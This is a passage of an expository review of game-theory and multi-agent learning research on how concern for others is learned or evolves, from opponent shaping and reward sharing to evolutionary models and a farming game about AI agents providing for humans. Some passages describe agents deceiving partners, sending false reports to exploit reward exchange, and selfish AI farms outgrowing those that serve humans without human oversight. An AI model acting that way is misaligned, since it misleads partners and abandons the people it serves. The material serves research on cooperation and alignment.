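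Letting one agent move first can also remove the hostile equilibrium, because the second mover no longer has to guess what its partner will do. If the second mover judges only conduct, with the same weights of 0.5 and −0.5, it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A first mover that knows this earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates even if it is selfish. But if the second mover also cares why the first mover cooperated, as in Levine's model, it may not cooperate in return, because a selfish agent would have cooperated too.

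## Learning agents that revise their concern for others

The conditional agent with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 reacts to a partner's tenth defection exactly as it did to the first. An agent with dynamic preferences can instead carry its concern weight w from one round to the next and revise it as it goes. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, w moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if the partner cooperated and a fifth of the way towards 0 if the partner defected:

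after cooperation, new w = 0.8w + 0.2

after defection, new w = 0.8w

The agent thinks no further than the current round, so it cooperates whenever w is at least 1/3.

Against a constant defector, an agent whose weight w starts at 0.5 cooperates twice, while w falls to 0.4 and then 0.32, and defects from the third round on. It earns 2 less in total than if it had defected from the start, which would have earned it 1 in each of the first two rounds. When its partner follows the same rule, the outcome depends on both starting weights. If both agents start at 0.5, they cooperate and their weights rise towards 1. If both start at 0.3, they defect, which lowers their weights further, so they never cooperate. If one starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.3, the first agent's cooperation in the first round raises the other's weight to 0.44, and both cooperate from the second round on.

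Because w moves slowly, the rule is forgiving. Once both weights are close to 1, a single mistaken defection lowers the injured agent's weight to about 0.8 and has no further effect, whereas two tit-for-tat players would go on retaliating in turn. A calculating partner can exploit this by alternating between defecting and cooperating. The agent's w then ends up swinging between about 0.44 and 0.56, and the agent never stops cooperating. The partner averages 3.5 a round and the agent 1.5, so a selfish partner does better by alternating than by always cooperating. Moving w half of the way each round would prevent this. Starting from 0.5, the agent and the alternating partner would exploit each other in turn and average 2 each. But such an agent would also stop cooperating with a new partner after a single defection.

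### Learning a concern weight along with a strategy

A learning agent often improves its strategy by gradient descent, taking many small steps in whichever direction most reduces its loss (its payoff with the sign reversed). If each agent does this as though its partner's strategy were fixed, both often end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Opponent shaping takes the partner's learning into account. In LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, agent 1 reduces

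L1(θ1, θ2 + predicted change in θ2)

where L1 is its loss, θ1 and θ2 are the two strategies, and the predicted change is one step of gradient descent on the partner's loss. Agent 1 therefore looks for a strategy that will lead its partner to learn behaviour that suits agent 1. Two LOLA agents can arrive at tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma although neither cares about the other. LOLA agents can also push each other away from stable outcomes, so a later method, stable opponent shaping (SOS), weakens the shaping as learning settles.

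Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, let the agents' preferences change as well. Agent 1 reduces L1 + c1L2 and agent 2 reduces L2 + c2L1, where c1 and c2 are concern weights. In each learning step, the agents first improve their strategies by SOS, using these combined losses. Each agent then adjusts its own weight in the direction it predicts will make its combined loss fall faster, taking into account how its partner's weight will respond. It uses past changes to estimate how much its partner's weight moves per unit change in its own, and assumes that this ratio will hold. Qiao and colleagues added this step because otherwise a hostile agent could exploit a friendly one that kept becoming friendlier.

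Once the strategies have nearly settled, the weights c1 and c2 each change in proportion to 1 − c1c2. They rise while their product is below 1, fall while it is above 1, and stop changing when it equals 1. One agent's combined loss is then a multiple of the other's, so both agents prefer the same outcomes. A product of 1 causes no problem here because the weights apply to material payoffs, not utilities. The weights can also stop before their product reaches 1 if small changes of strategy no longer affect either agent's loss.

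The Tandem game shows what there is to gain. Each agent picks a number, x or y, and agent 1's loss is (x + y)² − 2x, while agent 2's is (x + y)² − 2y. Each benefits from raising its own number, but both pay for the size of the sum. Selfish agents stop at a sum of 1, where an equal split gives each a loss of 0. With both weights at 1, they stop at a sum of 0.5 and each gains 0.25. The experiments covered this and five other games, first with weights that Qiao and colleagues chose and then with weights that the agents learned. The table gives the payoffs, with the concern weights in brackets:

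| Game | Selfish agents (SOS) | Fixed weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | about 0 and 0 | 0.24 and 0.26 (1 and 1) | 0.26 and 0.24 (1.00 and 1.00) |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 (1 and 1) | −1 and −1 (0.60 and 0.60) |
| Dividing $10 | 7.20 and 2.66 | 5.00 and 5.00 (1 and −1) | 5.36 and 4.63 (2.04 and 1.48) |
| Matching pennies | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 (−1 and −1) | 0 and 0 (−0.06 and −0.04) |
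| Stackelberg game | 2.02 and 0.97 | 3.00 and 2.00 (1 and 1) | 3.00 and 2.00 (3.17 and 2.04) |
| Stag hunt | 0.90 and 0.90 | 3.89 and 3.89 (1 and 1) | 4.00 and 4.00 (9.35 and 9.15) |

In matching pennies, one player wins what the other loses, so the players cannot gain by cooperating. In the Stackelberg game, both players would gain if one could commit in advance. Concern for the other raises the players' total payoff in the Tandem game, the Stackelberg game and the stag hunt, and makes the division of $10 more equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents that shape each other already reach the cooperative outcome, so adding concern brings no further improvement.

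Learning the weights gives almost no better results than choosing good ones, but it removes the need to know in advance that mutual goodwill suits the stag hunt and mutual hostility does no harm in matching pennies. Qiao and colleagues also tested thousands of two-player games with random payoffs between −7 and 7. Agents that learned their weights averaged a combined payoff of about 2.6 to 2.7, compared with 2.4 to 2.5 for the selfish methods, closing a little over a fifth of the gap between the selfish methods and the benchmark.

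All those figures come from agents paired with others of the same kind. Against selfish learners, the method was less reliable. In the Tandem game, the agent learned a positive weight and a LOLA agent exploited it. In the stag hunt, it turned hostile and settled for the safe payoff of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, it matched LOLA and SOS agents but turned hostile towards a third kind of selfish learner and did worse. Qiao and colleagues attribute these failures to the partners' fixed preferences, which the method was not built to model. The published update rule may make this worse. It adds up the squared past changes in each agent's weight, multiplies the two sums, and sets the estimated ratio to 1 whenever the product is close to zero. A selfish partner's weight never changes, so the product is always zero, and the rule, taken literally, would have the agent keep expecting its partner to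 match every increase in goodwill.

The method also needs full access to the partner's losses and learning algorithm. The evidence that agents can learn useful concern weights this way comes only from very small two-player games, in which each strategy consists of at most five numbers.

### Giving a share to whoever helps

An agent that cannot see its partner's losses can still tell whether the partner's actions helped it. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built an algorithm called LASE on this idea. At every step, agent i gives agent j a share of its own reward:

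share = (value of what happened − value that i expected) / ((n − 1) × (best value − worst value))

Value here means agent i's estimate of its own long-run reward. The expected value is an average over the actions j might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The best and worst values are the highest and lowest that j could have brought about. The number of agents is n. If the result is negative, i gives nothing. Agent i has to see the others' actions but not their rewards. It predicts j's action by estimating what j can see and what an agent pursuing its own reward would do in that situation.

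In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner always adds 3 to an agent's payoff by cooperating. If the agent thought its partner would cooperate with probability p, and looks only at the current round, the formula gives a cooperator a share 1 − p of the agent's reward and a defector nothing. The gift for cooperating therefore shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure that its partner will cooperate, which keeps two such agents from cooperating all the time. If both cooperate with probability p and know it, cooperating earns 3 − 4p more than defecting once the gifts are counted, so cooperating is better only while p is below 3/4. When p is 3/4, an agent gives a cooperator a quarter of its reward, the same share that reward exchange required in this game.

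Kong and colleagues used payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, which weaken the temptation to defect. Two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. The researchers also simulated the learning process for many other payoffs. In prisoner's dilemmas, the agents settled at cooperating more than half the time, but not always.

A LASE agent's gift gives the recipient a stake in the agent's success, so the recipient comes to care about that success, but the gift does not make the agent care more about the recipient. The formula for the share also stays the same, although the agent's estimates improve with experience. In that respect, the agent resembles one with conditional preferences whose beliefs about others are still developing.

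The larger tests used small maps, mostly with two or four agents. In a sequential stag hunt and a game about clearing snowdrifts, LASE agents came close to the highest possible totals of 20 and 120, respectively. In a four-agent version of Clean Up, one agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but the other three gave it larger gifts than they gave each other. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal rewards, the group scored 0.80 after gifts, compared with 0.50 for agents that all maximised the group's total. The record of who cleaned comes from a single training run, because the division of labour differs between runs.

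Predicting others' behaviour mainly reduced how much reward agents gave away. When Kong and colleagues had agents assume instead that others were equally likely to take any action, performance fell only slightly, but the average gift in Clean Up rose from 35% to 46% of an agent's reward.

LASE agents also played with partners that did not share their algorithm. In one experiment, a LASE agent played with three scripted agents, one that always cleaned, one that only picked apples and one that moved at random. It gave more to the cleaner than to the apple picker. In another, a LASE agent played with three selfish learners, and its gifts led one of them to clean. With the same kind of partners, an agent that maximised the group's total raised it to a similar level, but did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. These experiments are better evidence of protection against exploitation than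 the earlier tests of agents with fixed concern, because those agents had trained only with their own kind. They did not test partners that learn to appear helpful to attract gifts.

### Training with borrowed preferences

Selfish agents can keep cooperating in a repeated game by using strategies such as tit for tat, but ordinary learners seldom find these strategies. Baker (2020) tries to solve this problem in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* by giving agents concern for others only during training. The method is called randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP).

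Baker starts from the fact that a learner follows its partner's lead if it has met different kinds of partner. An agent trained half the time against constant defectors and half the time against tit for tat learns to defect against the defectors and cooperate with tit for tat. Selfish agents that train together all come to defect, so they have no reason to distinguish between partners. Giving agents random preferences exposes them to different kinds of partner.

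Before each episode, the training program sorts the agents into random groups. Within a group, each agent's reward becomes a weighted average of the members' rewards, with random weights. Two agents share a group in half of all episodes. The program then shows each agent all of these weights with random errors added, and tells it the likely size of the errors, which is drawn separately for each agent up to a maximum. One agent may therefore know that it shares rewards with its partner, while the partner has to infer this from the first agent's behavior.

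The main experiment uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, so a linear altruist would need a concern weight above 1/2 to cooperate. During training, each round has a 10% chance of being the last. With these payoffs, tit for tat can sustain cooperation between selfish players if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Here it is 90%, so a cooperative equilibrium is easily available, and the difficulty is learning to reach it.

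In the tests, every agent received only its own reward and knew this for certain. Agents trained only with selfish preferences always defected. RUSP agents, whose preferences had changed from episode to episode in training, mostly cooperated with each other, and over ten rounds they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. These results are averages of ten separate training runs. Since the agents had no concern for others in the tests, the reciprocity they had learned was instrumental.

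Baker then altered parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the training | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Both agents see the same errors in the weights | They always defect |
| Both face errors of the same likely size, but see different ones | They cooperate, but often with a constant defector too |
| Agents know all the weights exactly | Reciprocity is less stable |
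| Agents know the weights exactly, and group members share rewards almost equally | Reciprocity never appears |
| Agents never train with earlier versions of one another | Reciprocity is much less stable |

The first two rows support Baker's explanation particularly well. Agents learn to read each other's behaviour only when one may know something the other does not, so noise alone is not enough. The test in the experiment on equal sharing was lenient. It counted an agent as reciprocal if, in ten rounds, it defected just once more against a defector than against a cooperator.

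A harder experiment tested whether agents would judge others by how they treated third parties. In each round, two of three agents, picked at random, played while the third watched. In one test, an agent only watched until the final round, then played against a scripted cooperator or defector it had observed. RUSP agents usually cooperated with the cooperator and defected against the defector, while selfish agents and RUSP agents without uncertainty never learned to. In another test, an agent played a few rounds with a RUSP partner, which then played against an agent that always defected. The first agent should have kept cooperating with its partner and defected against the newcomer. It did favour its partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but only if agents had often trained with earlier versions of one another. Baker later found that allowing negative weights in training produced reputations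 more reliably, but reports this only as an informal observation.

RUSP can also lead agents to form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses one other agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents ended up earning nothing, but RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted for the whole episode, even though a partner could gain in the short run by switching.

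In Oasis, three agents with simulated bodies compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. In the strongest result, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had teamed up against it. Cooperation raised average rewards above those of selfish agents, but it harmed the third agent. The alliances were also imperfect, since agents trained in fixed teams of two and one did better. Training for 1,000 iterations took about 3.8 million episodes.

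RUSP also reached cooperative outcomes in Harvest and Cleanup, but random concern for others was enough there, and uncertainty about relationships made no difference. The evidence that uncertainty matters therefore comes from simple games with two, three or five agents and from the three-agent food game. Baker leaves larger groups to later work and expects that with more agents it will be much harder to tell whose actions produced a reward.

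### Constant and changing concern compared

These algorithms change much more than the concern weight, so they do not show what varying the weight achieves by itself. A model of where people live offers a simpler comparison. In 1971, Thomas Schelling showed that people with fairly mild preferences about their neighbours can end up in a segregated city that suits few of them. Okada, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical cooperation model for mitigating the segregation phase in Schelling's model*, studied a version in which residents care about crowding. Their city has 25 blocks with 100 homes each, and everybody is happiest in a block that is half full. If ρ is the share of occupied homes in a block, each resident's satisfaction is 4ρ(1 − ρ), which is 1 at ρ = 0.5 and 0 when the block is empty or full.

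When residents consider a move, they weigh up

own gain + α × everyone else's gain

so α is a concern weight. If α is zero, people leave sparse blocks for half-full ones. They keep arriving after those blocks pass the ideal density, because an overcrowded block is still better than an almost empty one. Nobody wants to be the first to move back, although that would benefit those left in the sparse blocks. The city ends up with crowded blocks and empty ones.

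Okada and colleagues compared a constant α with one that depended on the density of the resident's block. The varying α fell towards zero in sparse and crowded blocks and was highest in half-full ones, where concern for others can change a decision. Residents of these good blocks will leave for a sparse block only if they care about the people there, whereas residents of bad blocks often help others by following their own interest. The simulation recalculated α as the city changed and kept its average over all blocks equal to the constant value.

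The varying α was far more effective than the constant one. With 30% of homes occupied, average satisfaction passed 0.9 at a constant α of 0.51, but when α varied, it did so at an average α of only 0.12. In one simulation with α at 0.1, satisfaction fell over time under the constant rule, and the fullest block reached a density of 0.83. Under the varying rule, satisfaction rose to 0.935 and the highest density was about 0.64.

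However, residents' average concern for others differs between the two cities. Empty blocks count towards the average α, and the varying rule gives them an α near zero. If half the blocks were empty, the residents' own average would be about twice the block average. Some of the advantage may therefore come from residents caring more about others. Okada and colleagues call their rule dynamic because the weights change as people move, but the rule itself never changes and takes no account of how anyone behaves. They interpret α as a tax that makes people pay for the effects of their moves on others, and which a city could vary from block to block. The residents who are best off would pay the most, and Okada and colleagues do not consider whether those residents would try to avoid the tax.

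Feelings that change in response to others' behaviour can help a group reach a stable arrangement. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann, 2022) studies agents that divide themselves into coalitions. Each agent assigns every other agent a number for how much it likes that agent's company, not how much it cares about that agent's payoff. In the paper's main example, Alice wants to be alone and Bob wants to be with Alice. If their preferences stay fixed, she keeps leaving and he keeps following her for ever.

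Suppose Bob values Alice's company at 3, Alice values Bob's at −2, and being alone is worth 0 to both. If Bob is resentful, his value for her falls by 1 each time she leaves. After three departures it is 0, so he no longer gains by following her and they stay apart. If Alice is appreciative instead, her value for him rises by 1 each time he joins her. After he has joined her twice it is 0, so she no longer gains by leaving and they stay together.

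Boehmer and colleagues prove more generally that resentful agents always reach a stable arrangement when they value a coalition by adding up their feelings about its members and newcomers need the members' consent. An agent can leave another only so many times before the other refuses to take it back. If newcomers do not need consent, resentment still guarantees stability provided that agents only join coalitions they prefer to being alone, whether they add up or average their feelings about the members.

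Without that proviso, resentment may not lead to stability. Boehmer and colleagues construct a cycle of 18 moves in which six agents, who judge coalitions by their average feelings toward the members, each leave every other agent once. All their feelings fall by the same amount, so they rank the relevant coalitions as before and the cycle starts again. It is not known whether this can happen when agents add up their feelings instead of averaging them. Appreciation usually does not guarantee stability, but in simulations both resentment and appreciation tended to make coalitions settle quickly.

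The proofs also require feelings to change by the same amount each time. If Bob's resentment grew by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, his value for Alice would never fall below 1 and he would chase her for ever. The rule that moves w a fifth of the way towards its target also takes ever smaller steps, but for a cooperator facing constant defection the target is 0, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so w still falls below it. The theorems show that agents stop moving, but they do not show that the resulting stable coalitions leave agents better off than before.

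### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can also make cooperation more rewarding without changing anyone's concern for others. Yang and colleagues introduced LIO (Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents) in 2020. In LIO, each agent learns how much extra reward to offer others for their actions. Kong and colleagues point out that LIO does not deduct these rewards from the giver's own reward, so it changes the total reward, whereas LASE deducts each gift from the giver's reward. LIO did worse than LASE in all four of their map-based games.

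*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such payments can stop working when the size of the rewards changes. An earlier method, MATE, uses payments of a fixed size. For cooperation to be dominant, the payment must be at least what an agent loses by cooperating with a defector, and at least a third of what it gains by defecting on a cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the payment must be at least 1. If every payoff becomes ten times larger, the game is strategically the same, but the minimum payment rises to 10.

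Unlike payments in fixed amounts, a fixed concern weight still sustains cooperation when rewards grow. A linear altruist cooperates whenever λ exceeds 1/3, because the benefit to its partner grows as fast as the reward it gives up.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, sets incentives by comparing rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its latest reward. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that reward. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. If a cooperator has been earning 0 while its partner defects and earns 4, the difference is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3 and mutual defection 1, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Because the adjustment depends on the payoffs, multiplying them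 all or adding the same amount to each doesn't change this result.

The experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a harvesting game with twelve. Each ran 20 times. When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in the larger games, with MATE slightly ahead in harvesting. In further tests, rewards grew steadily, shrank, jumped or fluctuated during training. DRIVE kept its agents cooperating, apart from brief lapses when fluctuating rewards came close to zero. MATE's performance deteriorated in almost every case and was sometimes worse than that of selfish learning. LIO maintained its performance only in the four-agent coin game.

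Inequity aversion also did badly, but the comparison in the prisoner's dilemma is unfair. Altmann and colleagues set the penalty for being ahead at β = 0.05. With their payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, an agent needs a β of at least 1/3 to prefer mutual cooperation to defecting on a cooperator, so these agents preferred to defect even before any reward changed.

DRIVE works only if agents report honestly and subtract the penalty from the reward they learn from. In the two-player game, a defector that ignores the exchange keeps its reward of 4, and the cooperator cannot collect anything from it. In larger groups, any honest neighbour that takes part can still penalise a defector that also takes part. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose penalties on agents that did nothing wrong, and they leave protection against this to future work.

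## Which preferences survive competition and selection

A learning agent revises its concern for others during its lifetime. A population's preferences can also change without any agent revising its own, because agents with some preferences multiply while others die out. Economists study this process with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. An agent's type determines its preferences, which guide its actions when it meets another agent. The two agents' actions determine their material payoffs, and types that earn more than average make up a larger share of the next generation.

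That last step depends only on material payoffs, not on utility. An altruist may be content to cooperate with a defector, but its material payoff of 0 determines how many offspring it has.

Suppose a share p of the population are unconditional altruists, the rest are selfish, and agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Altruists earn 3 from each other and nothing from selfish agents, so they average 3p. Selfish agents earn 4 from altruists and 1 from each other, so they average 1 + 3p, which is 1 more than altruists whatever p is. If agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, a population that starts half altruistic is 38% altruistic after one generation, 24% after two and 12% after three.

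Levine's types, whose concern for a partner depends partly on the partner's altruism, do much better if they can recognise each other. With a = 0.5 and λ = 1, they cooperate with their own kind and defect on selfish agents. Their average payoff is 1 + 2p, where p is their share of the population, while selfish agents always earn 1. They therefore spread from any starting share, though slowly while they seldom meet each other. Starting from 50% of the population, they reach 67% after one generation and 82% after two.

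When types are hidden, Levine's altruists cooperate with everybody if they make up more than a third of the population, and with nobody if they make up less. Cooperating puts them at a disadvantage to selfish agents, so selection reduces their share to about a third. They then behave exactly like selfish agents, so selection stops reducing their share and their altruistic preferences survive, although nobody cooperates.

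| Competing with selfish agents | Their average payoff | Selfish agents' average payoff | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional altruists | 3p | 1 + 3p | falls towards zero |
| Levine's altruists, types visible | 1 + 2p | 1 | rises towards one |
| Levine's altruists, types hidden, p above 1/3 | 3p | 1 + 3p | falls to about 1/3 |
| Levine's altruists, types hidden, p below 1/3 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |

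Even where types are visible, recognisers can lose their protection against selfish agents. Suppose some unconditional altruists appear and the recognisers cooperate with them. With no selfish agents around, both types earn 3, so selection does not stop the altruists' share of the population from growing by chance. Once that share exceeds two-thirds, a selfish newcomer earns more than 3 on average, because it gets 4 from each altruist and 1 from each recogniser.

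### A fixed weight that everyone can see

Recognition helps only if some available preference makes good use of it. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, let a fixed degree of altruism evolve among agents who know each other's preferences exactly. Each agent maximises

(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × the other's payoff

so δ = 0 is selfish, and the concern weight λ equals δ/(1 − δ). The two agents play an equilibrium of the game as they see it, but they reproduce according to their material payoffs.

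T, R, P and S are the payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. An agent with concern weight δ returns cooperation if δ exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), and cooperates even with a defector if δ exceeds (P − S)/(T − S). When the second threshold is higher, an agent whose δ lies between the two is a conditional cooperator. Its δ is constant, but it cooperates with altruists and defects on selfish agents because it knows what each will do. Such agents can exist only if R + P is greater than T + S.

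In the running game, both sums are 4 and both thresholds are 1/4, which corresponds to λ = 1/3. No weight makes an agent a conditional cooperator, so only unconditional types exist and the selfish ones win. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 3.5 instead of 3, the first threshold would fall to 1/8, and agents with λ between 1/7 and 1/3 would be conditional cooperators.

Salahshour and Couzin simulated 10,000 agents, all selfish at first, with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Cooperation evolved when R was above 4, the range in which conditional cooperators are possible. No type dominated permanently. Conditional cooperators suppressed defectors but sometimes defected on each other, because the model has them randomise when both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. In the running game with R = 3.5, two of them with λ = 0.25 would each cooperate only 40% of the time. Unconditional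 altruists avoided that loss and spread, but defectors could then exploit them, and the cycle repeated. Placing the agents on a grid, so that they met only their neighbours, made little difference.

Salahshour and Couzin conclude that such agents solve all the known strategic problems of two-player, two-action games. This is too strong for the prisoner's dilemma, because the running game and many others fail the condition on R + P. The conclusion also depends on agents seeing each other's altruism perfectly, which Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge may not hold outside small groups or groups with reliable reputations.

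Agents with other preferences could also cooperate in the running game. An inequity-averse agent that prefers to match its partner's action defects if it can see that the partner is selfish. Two such agents who recognise each other can settle on cooperation and then earn 1 + 2p, as Levine's types do. In 1990 Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion as a secret handshake, in which newcomers treat the existing population as everyone else does but cooperate among themselves.

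Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya turned this into a general result in 2007. If agents meet at random, see each other's preferences perfectly and may have any preferences over outcomes, only behaviour that gives the pair the highest total payoff, called efficient behaviour, can survive. If preferences are completely hidden, selfish behaviour survives. These results still hold when visibility is slightly imperfect or secrecy is slightly incomplete.

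Visible preferences can also lead a selfish partner to treat an agent better, as Marco's did when Linda invested in his company. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that in almost any game, some departure from selfishness benefits an agent if others can see it, as Heller and Mohlin report in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019). In some games, the useful departure is spite or a taste for aggressive bargaining rather than kindness.

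### Imperfect recognition and deception

Recognisers can outcompete selfish agents without identifying them every time. Suppose the population consists of recognisers, who detect a partner's type with probability r and otherwise assume that the partner is also a recogniser. Recognisers earn 3 from each other. A rare selfish agent earns 1 when its partner detects its type and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 3r. This is less than 3 when r is above 1/3, so the selfish agent's share of the population then shrinks.

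This calculation treats r as given, but selfish agents have an incentive to lower it. Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In their model, a type consists of a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. If it succeeds, it sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what it will do. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium.

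Heller and Mohlin prove that, in almost all games, only efficient play can be stable, even if deception always works and barely reduces an agent's fitness. But in games where agents can punish a partner, efficient play is stable only if the gain from defecting unilaterally is smaller than the effective cost of deception. To define this cost, they take each level of sophistication above the lowest and divide the fitness an agent loses by having that level by the probability that it deceives an agent at the lowest level. The effective cost is the smallest of these ratios.

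In the running game, defecting on a cooperator raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 4. Suppose an agent can adopt a level that fools naive partners half the time but reduces its own payoff by 0.3. It earns 4 when the trick works and cooperates for 3 when it doesn't, so its average payoff is 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2, which beats the 3 that honest cooperators earn. If the reduction is 0.6, the agent averages only 2.9 and dies out. The effective cost is the reduction divided by the probability of fooling a partner. It is 0.6 in the first case, which is less than the gain of 1 from defecting, and 1.2 in the second, which is more.

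When deception is too easy, the theory predicts that the population has no stable state. Even selfish play is unstable, because it is inefficient. This result depends on the assumption that equally sophisticated agents always see each other's preferences, which lets cooperative agents recognize each other through a "secret handshake" however good others become at deception.

### Meeting one's own kind

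Altruists can also survive without recognising each other if they meet often enough, for instance because offspring stay near their parents. Suppose an agent meets its own kind with probability σ and a random member of the population otherwise. Unconditional altruists then average 3σ + 3(1 − σ)p, and selfish agents average 1 + 3(1 − σ)p. Altruists do better whenever σ is above 1/3.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied this situation in 2013 for agents with hidden preferences and a fixed degree of assortment, which is σ in the example. The preferences that succeed in their model belong to what they call homo moralis:

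utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does

The second term is a Kantian test of what would happen if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull found that selection favours the agent whose κ equals σ. In the running game, homo moralis facing a cooperator gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and 4 − 3κ from defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 3κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates in both cases if κ is above 1/3. When κ equals σ, this is exactly when assortment is strong enough to reward cooperation.

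Neither calculation explains why similar agents would meet. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), agents choose their partners. A match lasts only if no two agents both prefer each other to their current partners. Partners may use a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, to decide who does what, provided neither wants to depart from the result.

A job with a good role and a bad role shows what partner choice rewards. If the partners take different roles, the one in the good role earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both take the same role, each earns 2. A selfish agent always takes the good role, so two selfish partners earn 2 each. An agent that cares only about the total (a linear altruist with λ = 1) takes the bad role opposite a selfish partner, since 6 is the highest possible total. It earns 1 while its partner earns 5, but has no reason to leave. The Kantian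 test does not distinguish between the roles, because each gives 2 if both partners choose it.

Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems when types are visible. Morally constrained selfish agents put efficiency first and their own payoff second. If one of them earns only 1, it can leave, find another of its kind and toss a coin for the roles, so that each earns 3 on average. Parochial efficient agents maximise the pair's total payoff but get utility only from partners of their own type, so they end up together and also average 3. No fixed weighting of an agent's own payoff and the total does as well in every game, which rules out every linear altruist with λ between 0 and 1.

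If types are hidden, agents choose partners by labels that anyone can see, with correct beliefs about the mix of types behind each label. A morally constrained agent may stay in a bad match because a new partner might be of another type and make things worse. A parochial agent runs no such risk, since partners of other types are worth nothing to it anyway. Only the parochial preferences keep their advantage in this setting, and agents with these preferences cooperate fully with each other and care nothing for anyone else. The result describes which matches could be stable if agents could search and negotiate without friction, but not whether or how fast agents would reach them.

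### Farms that feed humans

For AI agents, those outsiders may include people. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether a population of agents can keep providing for humans when doing so slows its growth and no human can intervene.

In Chassang's farming game, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. In each period, every agent plants a crop and meets a random grower of the other crop. Each can see what kind of partner it faces before deciding whether to trade. If both agree, they turn their crops into beer. Each agent then chooses how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and surviving agents win the vacant places in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits the preferences of the agent that won it.

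Concern for humans is harder to sustain in the farming game than cooperation is in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two recognisers who meet earn more than two selfish agents do, so they can spread from small numbers. In the farming game, two agents who each send half their beer to humans expand half as fast as two selfish ones. Earlier models of costly punishment, such as one by Robert Boyd and colleagues in 2003, relied on cooperative groups outgrowing others, an advantage that a group of generous agents lacks here.

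The only weapon generous farms have is to refuse trade. Chassang first compares three kinds of agent mathematically, with every harvest equal to 1:

- Altruists share with humans and trade with anyone, so selfish farms trade just as often, invest more and take over.
- Finite-order enforcers also refuse some partners. A first-order enforcer refuses farms that don't share, a second-order enforcer refuses farms that don't refuse such farms, and so on up to some fixed level.
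- Recursive enforcers, which Chassang calls altruistic norm enforcers, refuse any partner that lacks any of their rules, including this one.

Finite-order enforcement fails starting with the highest-order rule, because nobody checks whether others enforce it. In a population of first-order enforcers, an altruist that shares but never refuses a trade does as well as everyone else, so altruists can become common by chance. If sharers give away half, a selfish farm can outgrow farms that share once altruists exceed half the population, because it then has enough altruists to trade with. A second-order rule would penalize altruists for not enforcing sharing, but nobody would check whether others enforce that rule.

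Recursive enforcement closes this gap because a farm that drops any rule loses all its trade with enforcers. If a share u of farms is selfish and enforcers give away half of what they make, enforcers invest 0.5(1 − u) on average and selfish farms invest u. Enforcers invest more while u is below 1/3, so they can defeat any small invasion. Above 1/3, the same rules leave them investing less than selfish farms. At u = 0.8, an enforcer refuses four partners out of five and gives away half of what it makes with the fifth, so it invests 0.1 while a selfish farm invests 0.8.

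When mutations keep arriving, this asymmetry determines the long-run outcome. In a population of ten farms, a single selfish farm among recursive enforcers eventually takes over about 2.6% of the time, while a single enforcer among selfish farms takes over about 0.005% of the time. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends only about one period in 500 in the enforcing state. Larger populations spend even less time there.

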